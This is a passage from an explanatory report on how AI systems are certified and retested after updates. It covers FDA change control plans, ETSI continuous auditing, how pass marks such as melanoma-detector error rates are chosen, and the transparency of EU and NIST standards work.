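| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. They also include zero, so the test did not show that version 2 is better. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients.

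A margin of 10 points is generous. With only 83 IPF patients, version 2 could have found about four fewer of them than version 1 and still passed. If each update were slightly worse than the last, the losses could add up to a serious decline. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did, prevents this.

The study that supported version 1's authorisation used the same 300 patients. Using them again makes the comparison fair and cheap, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a new independent validation. If the developers choose between future versions by their results on these patients, the chosen version's score will be partly luck, as with the laboratory that tried 20 prompts. The cases also come from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so they may not reveal a problem with newer scanners.

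Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had one. Eglovitch (2026) reports their findings in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Uptake may be low partly because the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Dabek and colleagues suspect other barriers, which nobody has identified.

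Outsiders also cannot always see what a plan allows. A list of the changes was reported for 90% of the plans, a testing protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the plans for notifying users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and only 33% on a notice in the software itself, so a doctor who does not reread the manual could miss the update.

The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed this description must be. A provider could therefore write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and learn only later whether that was detailed enough.

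### Which changes void a test result?

A model service has several parts that can change separately, often without the customer's knowledge. A change to one part may affect only some results. The table gives a reasonable minimum for retesting after each kind of change.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Any ability or behaviour may differ | Everything |
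| System prompt | The model refuses more or less often, answers at a different length or uses its tools differently | Safety tests and a sample of the ability tests |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests get through, or the service blocks harmless ones | Misuse and refusal tests; scores measured with safeguards off still hold |
| Tools or scaffold | An agent can reach new systems or take new actions | Agent and security tests; scores measured without tools still hold |
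| Serving software or chips | Rounding differs, or the software cuts replies short | Old and new set-ups on the same items |
| None | Attackers find new methods, or users start asking for different things | Red teaming and a sample of recent requests |

A certificate can be checked against this table only if it lists the weights, system prompt, safeguards, tools and serving set-up that the laboratory tested. The developer can keep the prompt secret and publish its checksum instead, which would still show whether the prompt had changed.

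Under a strict version of the FIPS 140 approach, every row except the last would require a new certificate. If a developer changed something each month and approval took six months, the service would have changed six more times by the time each certificate was issued. Like the agencies, customers would have to choose between an old certified service and a newer, uncertified one that might have fixed a dangerous fault.

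A change control plan would handle some rows much better. Suppose a developer wants to save memory by storing model A's weights in 8 bits instead of 16. Its plan could require both versions to answer the same 500 science questions five times each, and permit the change only if the developer is 95% confident that accuracy on those questions has fallen by less than 2 points. With five trials, each score in the earlier example had a standard error of 0.45 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 0.45, or 0.63 points. The 8-bit version would pass if it scored no more than about 1 point below the 16-bit version (2 − 1.645 × 0.63).

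With only one trial per question, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so the 8-bit version would have to score slightly higher than the 16-bit one to pass. The plan would also need tests of refusals, long replies and other languages, because compression could damage these without affecting scores on science questions.

New weights are much harder to plan for. Fibresolve's second version had the same task as its first, and each answer could be checked against a diagnosis. A new general-purpose model may have abilities that no test in the plan measures, and developers often cannot predict them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that even an authorised FDA plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. For a chatbot, a plan could specify which tests to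 run on new weights and what results would stop a release, but those tests would be close to a full evaluation.

### Continuous auditing

Another possibility is to keep testing for as long as the service runs. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a voluntary specification from ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, sets out a method for this. ETSI expects future harmonised standards to require continuous assessment, but accepts that the AI Act does not explicitly require it.

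The provider collects the requirements that apply to its system and records each one in a machine-readable file as a measurement with a threshold and a schedule. Software then gathers evidence such as logs and test results, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. It repeats this assessment on the agreed schedule and whenever the provider deploys a new model. Signs of trouble, such as falling performance or a security anomaly, can also trigger an assessment. The people who rely on the audit approve the method at the start, and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

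One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and might leak their personal data. Every week and at each deployment, software scans the assistant's logs and a sample of its outputs for names, email addresses and telephone numbers. The assistant passes if no more than 0.5% contain such data, and in the sample report the figure is 0.3%.

The example doesn't give the number of outputs and logs scanned. If it was 1,000, with three leaks, the 95% interval would extend to almost 0.9%, so the evidence wouldn't show that the true rate was below 0.5%. The scanner may also miss some leaks. ETSI requires providers to identify the sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but the example has no guard band to allow for it.

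Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of failing a system that meets the requirement, and the results are independent from week to week, the system has a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. In ETSI's other example, which monitors a sales forecasting model, the software reports a problem after the measure has been too high for three days in a row. Waiting for repeated failures reduces false alarms but lets a real fault continue for longer.

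ETSI also describes a "living certificate". The provider continuously sends evidence to the certifier, whose software can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. If a system contains a part from another company, such as a language model, the provider's software can query that company's own assessment. This would help a provider that would otherwise learn of an update to that part only when its own product went wrong.

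The evidence still comes from the provider, which also chooses the measurements and thresholds, although an outside auditor may have to approve them. A provider could mislead a certifier by sending logs from a well-behaved copy of the system. ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of the evidence, but liability helps only if someone can detect the deception.

### Choosing between the three designs

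| | Certify a fixed version | Certify a process for change | Test continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Full tests and review for every version | A thorough review of the plan, then a comparison for each change | Building automatic tests and running them throughout the service's life |
| Delay to an update | Months, or years with a long queue | As long as the planned tests take; a full review for anything outside the plan | None if tests run after release; as long as the tests take if the update has to pass first |
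| What it can miss | Everything that happens after certification | Effects that the planned tests do not measure, and gradual decline if each version only has to match the last | Harm between tests, and anything that software cannot measure |

Few reliable cost figures exist. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market research firm ABI Research, estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. A large AI developer could pay that sum for every version but could not wait that long each time. For a small company that adapts an open model, the cost may be the greater obstacle.

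The designs work best in combination. A certificate could cover one dated configuration and include a change plan for the system prompt and the serving software. New weights, or new tools that let an agent act on other systems, would need a new evaluation. An urgent safety fix could go out at once, with the certificate marked as provisional until the developer completed the tests.

Continuous tests would then serve mainly to catch changes that the developer missed or did not report. An outside tester should run at least some of them through an ordinary customer account, so that the results do not depend on the developer's logs. Such testing would use up private test questions quickly.

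## Who should set the pass mark, and is it too early to set one?

Change plans and continuous tests both need a pass mark. For the science test, the buyer set it at 80%. General AI standards require a provider to choose measures, run tests, justify the results and keep records, but they seldom set a pass mark.

The AI Act is just as open, requiring high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Before a provider can claim to have met this requirement, it has to choose the measures, balance them against one another, select the test data and set the acceptable result. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that each of these decisions involves a value judgement. They use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

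### One skin-cancer test, several defensible answers

The makers of one such app advertised 99.8% accuracy. If 20 out of 10,000 people have melanoma, software that never flags anyone is also 99.8% accurate, but it misses all 20 cases. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two better detectors. Detector X finds 19 of the 20 cancers but refers 500 healthy people to a specialist, while Detector Y finds 12 and refers 50 healthy people.

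| Measure | Flags nobody | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Recall (share of cancers found) | 0% | 95% | 60% |
| Precision (share of referrals with cancer) | None referred | 3.7% | 19.4% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy (average for the sick and the healthy) | 50% | 95% | 80% |

Y scores higher than X on accuracy and F1, but X scores higher on balanced accuracy. All the figures are correct. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a needless referral the same weight, so a provider that reports only accuracy has made a medical and moral judgement, perhaps without noticing.

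The provider could make the judgement explicit by counting each missed cancer as U needless referrals. X has a penalty of U + 500 and Y has 8U + 50, so X is better if U is above about 64. Someone has to defend the value chosen for U, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using any such factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against a health service's efficiency, which is ethically controversial.

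Combined scores make the weighting harder to see. The F-score, for example, gives recall more weight as its setting β increases. At β = 2, a common choice when recall matters more, Y still scores higher than X. X scores higher only when β is above 6, which few readers would guess from the formula.

Melanoma can look different in different populations, so the provider may want to balance the test set by sex, skin tone and age. A test set balanced separately for women and for dark-skinned patients may still contain hardly any dark-skinned women. Two sexes, five skin tones and four age bands make 40 groups, so 200 melanoma images would give an average of five per group. That is far too few to measure recall, so the provider has to decide which groups to measure well.

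The acceptable result depends on what the software is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while other people see a general practitioner first. Software that replaced the dermatologists would have to outperform them, but software that only assisted the general practitioner might not need to. Even "as good as a human" is ambiguous, since it could mean the average dermatologist or the best one.

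Under the AI Act, providers must document and justify their measures and report the expected accuracy for particular groups of people. Neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe which measure to use for which purpose, or how to justify the choice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European accuracy standard to stay procedural too, because standards committees usually avoid hard value questions and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates. Their paper analyses the law and the methods but doesn't survey providers, so it shows that these choices can change whether a product passes, but not how often providers choose badly.

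A standard could still remove part of the problem without setting a pass mark. If it required four counts for each group (cancers found, cancers missed, healthy people referred and healthy people cleared), anyone could calculate every measure in the table and apply their own weighting.

### General methods and sector limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods, records and kinds of evidence for all AI systems, and that sector standards, which they call profiles, add the limits. For example, a general standard could specify how to test whether a system's stated confidence matches its success rate. A profile for clinical software could then require a minimum sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity at a stated prevalence of the disease. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits.

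This suits the melanoma detector well. Medical regulators already know something about the consequences of a missed cancer, and laboratories could use the same methods and tools for several sectors. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector and digital authorities may each assume that the other is checking something.

Sector-specific standards are also mostly missing in Europe. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first published standard for the AI Act as not specific to any sector. Two technical reports related to accuracy were in progress when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, but they are organised by task (computer vision and language), and language software may be used in sectors as different as the courts and retail.

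The proposal is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a school all build services on one such model. The proposal still works here, because each service has a known use. The developer could supply evidence from the general tests, and each customer would test its own service against its sector's limits. The limits would have to apply to the finished service, since a hospital may need frank answers about drug doses that a school would want the model to refuse to give.

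But many people use a chatbot directly. Someone who uploads a photograph of a mole may get much the same answer as from a medical app, although nobody has sold the chatbot as a medical device. A clinical profile would apply only if its scope included general chatbots that answer health questions. Other dangers are not specific to one sector. A model that can help an amateur carry out a cyberattack is dangerous whichever company runs the service.

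The AI Act already regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The layered proposal therefore also needs limits on the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models, whatever the customer's sector. Governments are better placed to set these limits than a hospital regulator or a developer, because the people at risk may never have used the model. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of harm. That would suit a new general-purpose model, but it doesn't help once a developer has published the weights.

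### Is it too early?

Opponents of early standards can argue that testing methods are still poor, and that a committee that fixed a test now might oblige laboratories to keep using a bad one. Bisconti and Galisai, who favour standards, concede that benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Harmful behaviour in language models can also arise from combinations of prompts and tools that no single score captures.

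Benchmarks also become outdated faster than committees write standards, so a benchmark chosen at the start of the work could well have stopped being useful by the time the standard is published. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it. A European standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes that it expects to reduce the average to four years, which is still too slow.

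The third objection is that a pass mark changes what developers build. Once car makers had emissions targets, the gap between emissions in tests and on the road grew. A legal pass mark on one benchmark would give AI developers a similar reason to train for that benchmark.

Supporters reply that regulators and buyers need an answer anyway. The AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. A hospital that has to choose a melanoma detector this year can't wait until researchers agree. Without a shared method, the maker of detector Y will advertise accuracy, the maker of X will advertise recall, and each will test on its own patients. Bisconti and Galisai add that every provider would have to invent its own way to prove compliance, and every assessor would have to learn each one.

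The European Commission has said it is concerned about the delay to the AI Act standards. It could issue guidance to fill the gap, or consider writing its own "common specifications" if the finished standards proved inadequate. Delay by the committees may therefore only shift the decision to officials, who would have to work with the same immature methods.

The objections apply most strongly to a pass mark on a named benchmark. They apply much less to common definitions, a requirement to report uncertainty, or a rule that laboratories keep their logs, all of which would remain useful if every current benchmark disappeared. Pass marks for narrow products such as the melanoma detector fall between these two cases, because doctors can eventually check each answer against a biopsy or the patient's later health.

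### New editions, expiry dates and unnamed benchmarks

One way to cope with benchmarks that stop being useful is to publish standards in frequent editions. Each report would then state which edition the laboratory followed. Scores from different editions would not be directly comparable, so laboratories would need to run some models under both. If the same model scored 84% under the old edition and 71% under the new one, readers could see that the test had become harder and the model had not necessarily got worse.

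An expiry date would force a decision about whether a test is still good enough. The test could expire on a fixed date or after an event, such as the publication of the answers or several models scoring above 95%. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but an event is a better sign that the test is becoming less useful. Either way, a replacement has to be ready by then, or buyers will have no valid test.

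The same problem affects model judges. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, found in its own evaluation that the whole testing process could break if the company behind a judge withdrew the model. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) recommends preparing a procedure for replacing the judge. A standard that named one judge could break in the same way.

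A standard can also set requirements for a benchmark without naming one, such as private questions, a minimum number of items, an answer key checked by outside experts and a confidence interval. This kind of standard stays useful as benchmarks change, and it gives developers no single test to target. But buyers still can't compare the scores of two developers who chose different benchmarks. NIST's TEVV-Athlon has the same limitation, since each organisation designs its own assessment.

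The best compromise is probably a stable standard for methods and reporting, with a separate register of approved tests with expiry dates. The register's managers could replace a worn-out test within weeks. In Europe, however, the Official Journal cites a particular edition of a standard. If the register were part of the standard, any change to it might require a new citation. If it were separate, its managers would decide, without going through the usual procedure, which tests companies had to pass. The Commission's October proposal raises a similar issue. It would allow interim documents to support conformity and would make more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies. This could save time but might give fewer people a say.

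### Who sits on the committees?

If choosing an error rate is a value judgement, it matters who makes it. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that the two bodies will have to make broad discretionary choices about protecting fundamental rights, as well as technical ones.

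In its complaint, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

The European Commission replied in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in the AI committee, JTC 21. This figure, which comes from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" may also include consultants with industry clients. A count of experts does not measure influence either, since a large company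 can pay people to attend every meeting, while a small charity may manage only a few.

The Commission also defended industry's role. Companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Small firms, consumers and trade unions have representatives too. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives Small Business Standards and three groups representing consumers, workers and environmental interests a total of about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards in all fields. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups on 3 December, still calls for stronger representation of small firms.

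The Commission decided not to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which bar conflicts of interest, because they would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against publishing affiliations, since doing so would exclude nobody. The code of conduct currently forbids participants from revealing other participants' identities or affiliations without consent.

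### Paying to read the rules

The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. Until then, the usual commercial rules apply. The German standards body, for instance, sells CEN's draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. The price is trivial for a large developer but may deter a volunteer who wants to read several drafts.

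In an answer attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed out that anyone may comment on a draft through the national bodies during the public enquiry. They also cited extra efforts for AI, including a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Under their rules, working documents stay within the participating organisations. The Commission supported this confidentiality, saying that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

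These arrangements let the public see a proposed limit but not the discussion that produced it. If the experts considered requiring 95% recall for a medical product but settled on 85%, an outsider could not find out who asked for the change or why. The Commission's October proposal would create free repositories for standards developed under EU law and add transparency requirements, but the Parliament and the Council still have to examine it.

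The European Ombudsman pursued the question of minutes and membership lists in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extended to these documents.

Her decision came on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

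The Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and identified problems such as the level of detail in their technical requirements, which supports the finding about substance. But the decision concerns only the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that the committees are balanced. The Commission also says it may not interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements, so a lawful but lenient error limit might pass its review.

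### The shortcut of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure in October 2025 so that the AI standards would be available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version.

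The two bodies called this exceptional and temporary. They said they had consulted the groups representing small firms, consumers and others, that the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. A draft still needs broad support from the national bodies to pass the enquiry, so a few experts cannot impose a text even when the vote is skipped.

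The treatment of comments is more troubling. If a patients' group showed during the enquiry that a test missed a common error, the standard could still be published unchanged. If the Commission then cited it, providers could rely on a test with a known fault until the next edition. The two bodies promise to start revising the standard immediately after publication, but that takes time too. CEN seems not to have used the shortcut for EN 18286, since it still held a formal vote.

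Consumer groups would prefer to keep some decisions away from standards bodies. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes checking new EU legislation to ensure that it does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Legislators can hardly set the required recall rate for every medical device, but they could give that job to a sector regulator, which would have to publish its reasons and could be challenged in court. Standards bodies would then concentrate on how to measure recall.

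### What civil society asked of NIST

NIST's procedure is simpler, since anyone can read its drafts for free and comment on them. On 31 March 2026, NFHA and 17 other organisations responded to AI 800-2, the draft on benchmark evaluations. NFHA had applied the draft to language models that recommend homes, to see whether the models steered buyers towards different areas because of race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluation could follow good practice at every later stage without ever testing for discrimination.

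The organisations asked NIST to include two kinds of discrimination in the objectives for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means that a system responds differently to identical requests from people in different protected groups, such as races or religions. Disparate impact means that its results disadvantage one group, even if it treats every request alike. A model that ignored race but relied heavily on postcodes could pass a test for disparate treatment but fail one for disparate impact.

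They also wanted evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences, to combine automated tests with human review, and to know what to do if they find harm. NFHA's experience supports using human review, since its manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

Some of the letter's requests, such as mandatory assessments, go beyond what NIST can deliver, because AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance. Recording what a benchmark can detect would fit easily into such guidance and doesn't require a pass mark. NIST could also include discrimination without inventing values of its own, because American civil rights law already prohibits it in housing and employment. But evaluators would still need to know how large a difference between groups is too large, and the 18 organisations did not propose a figure.
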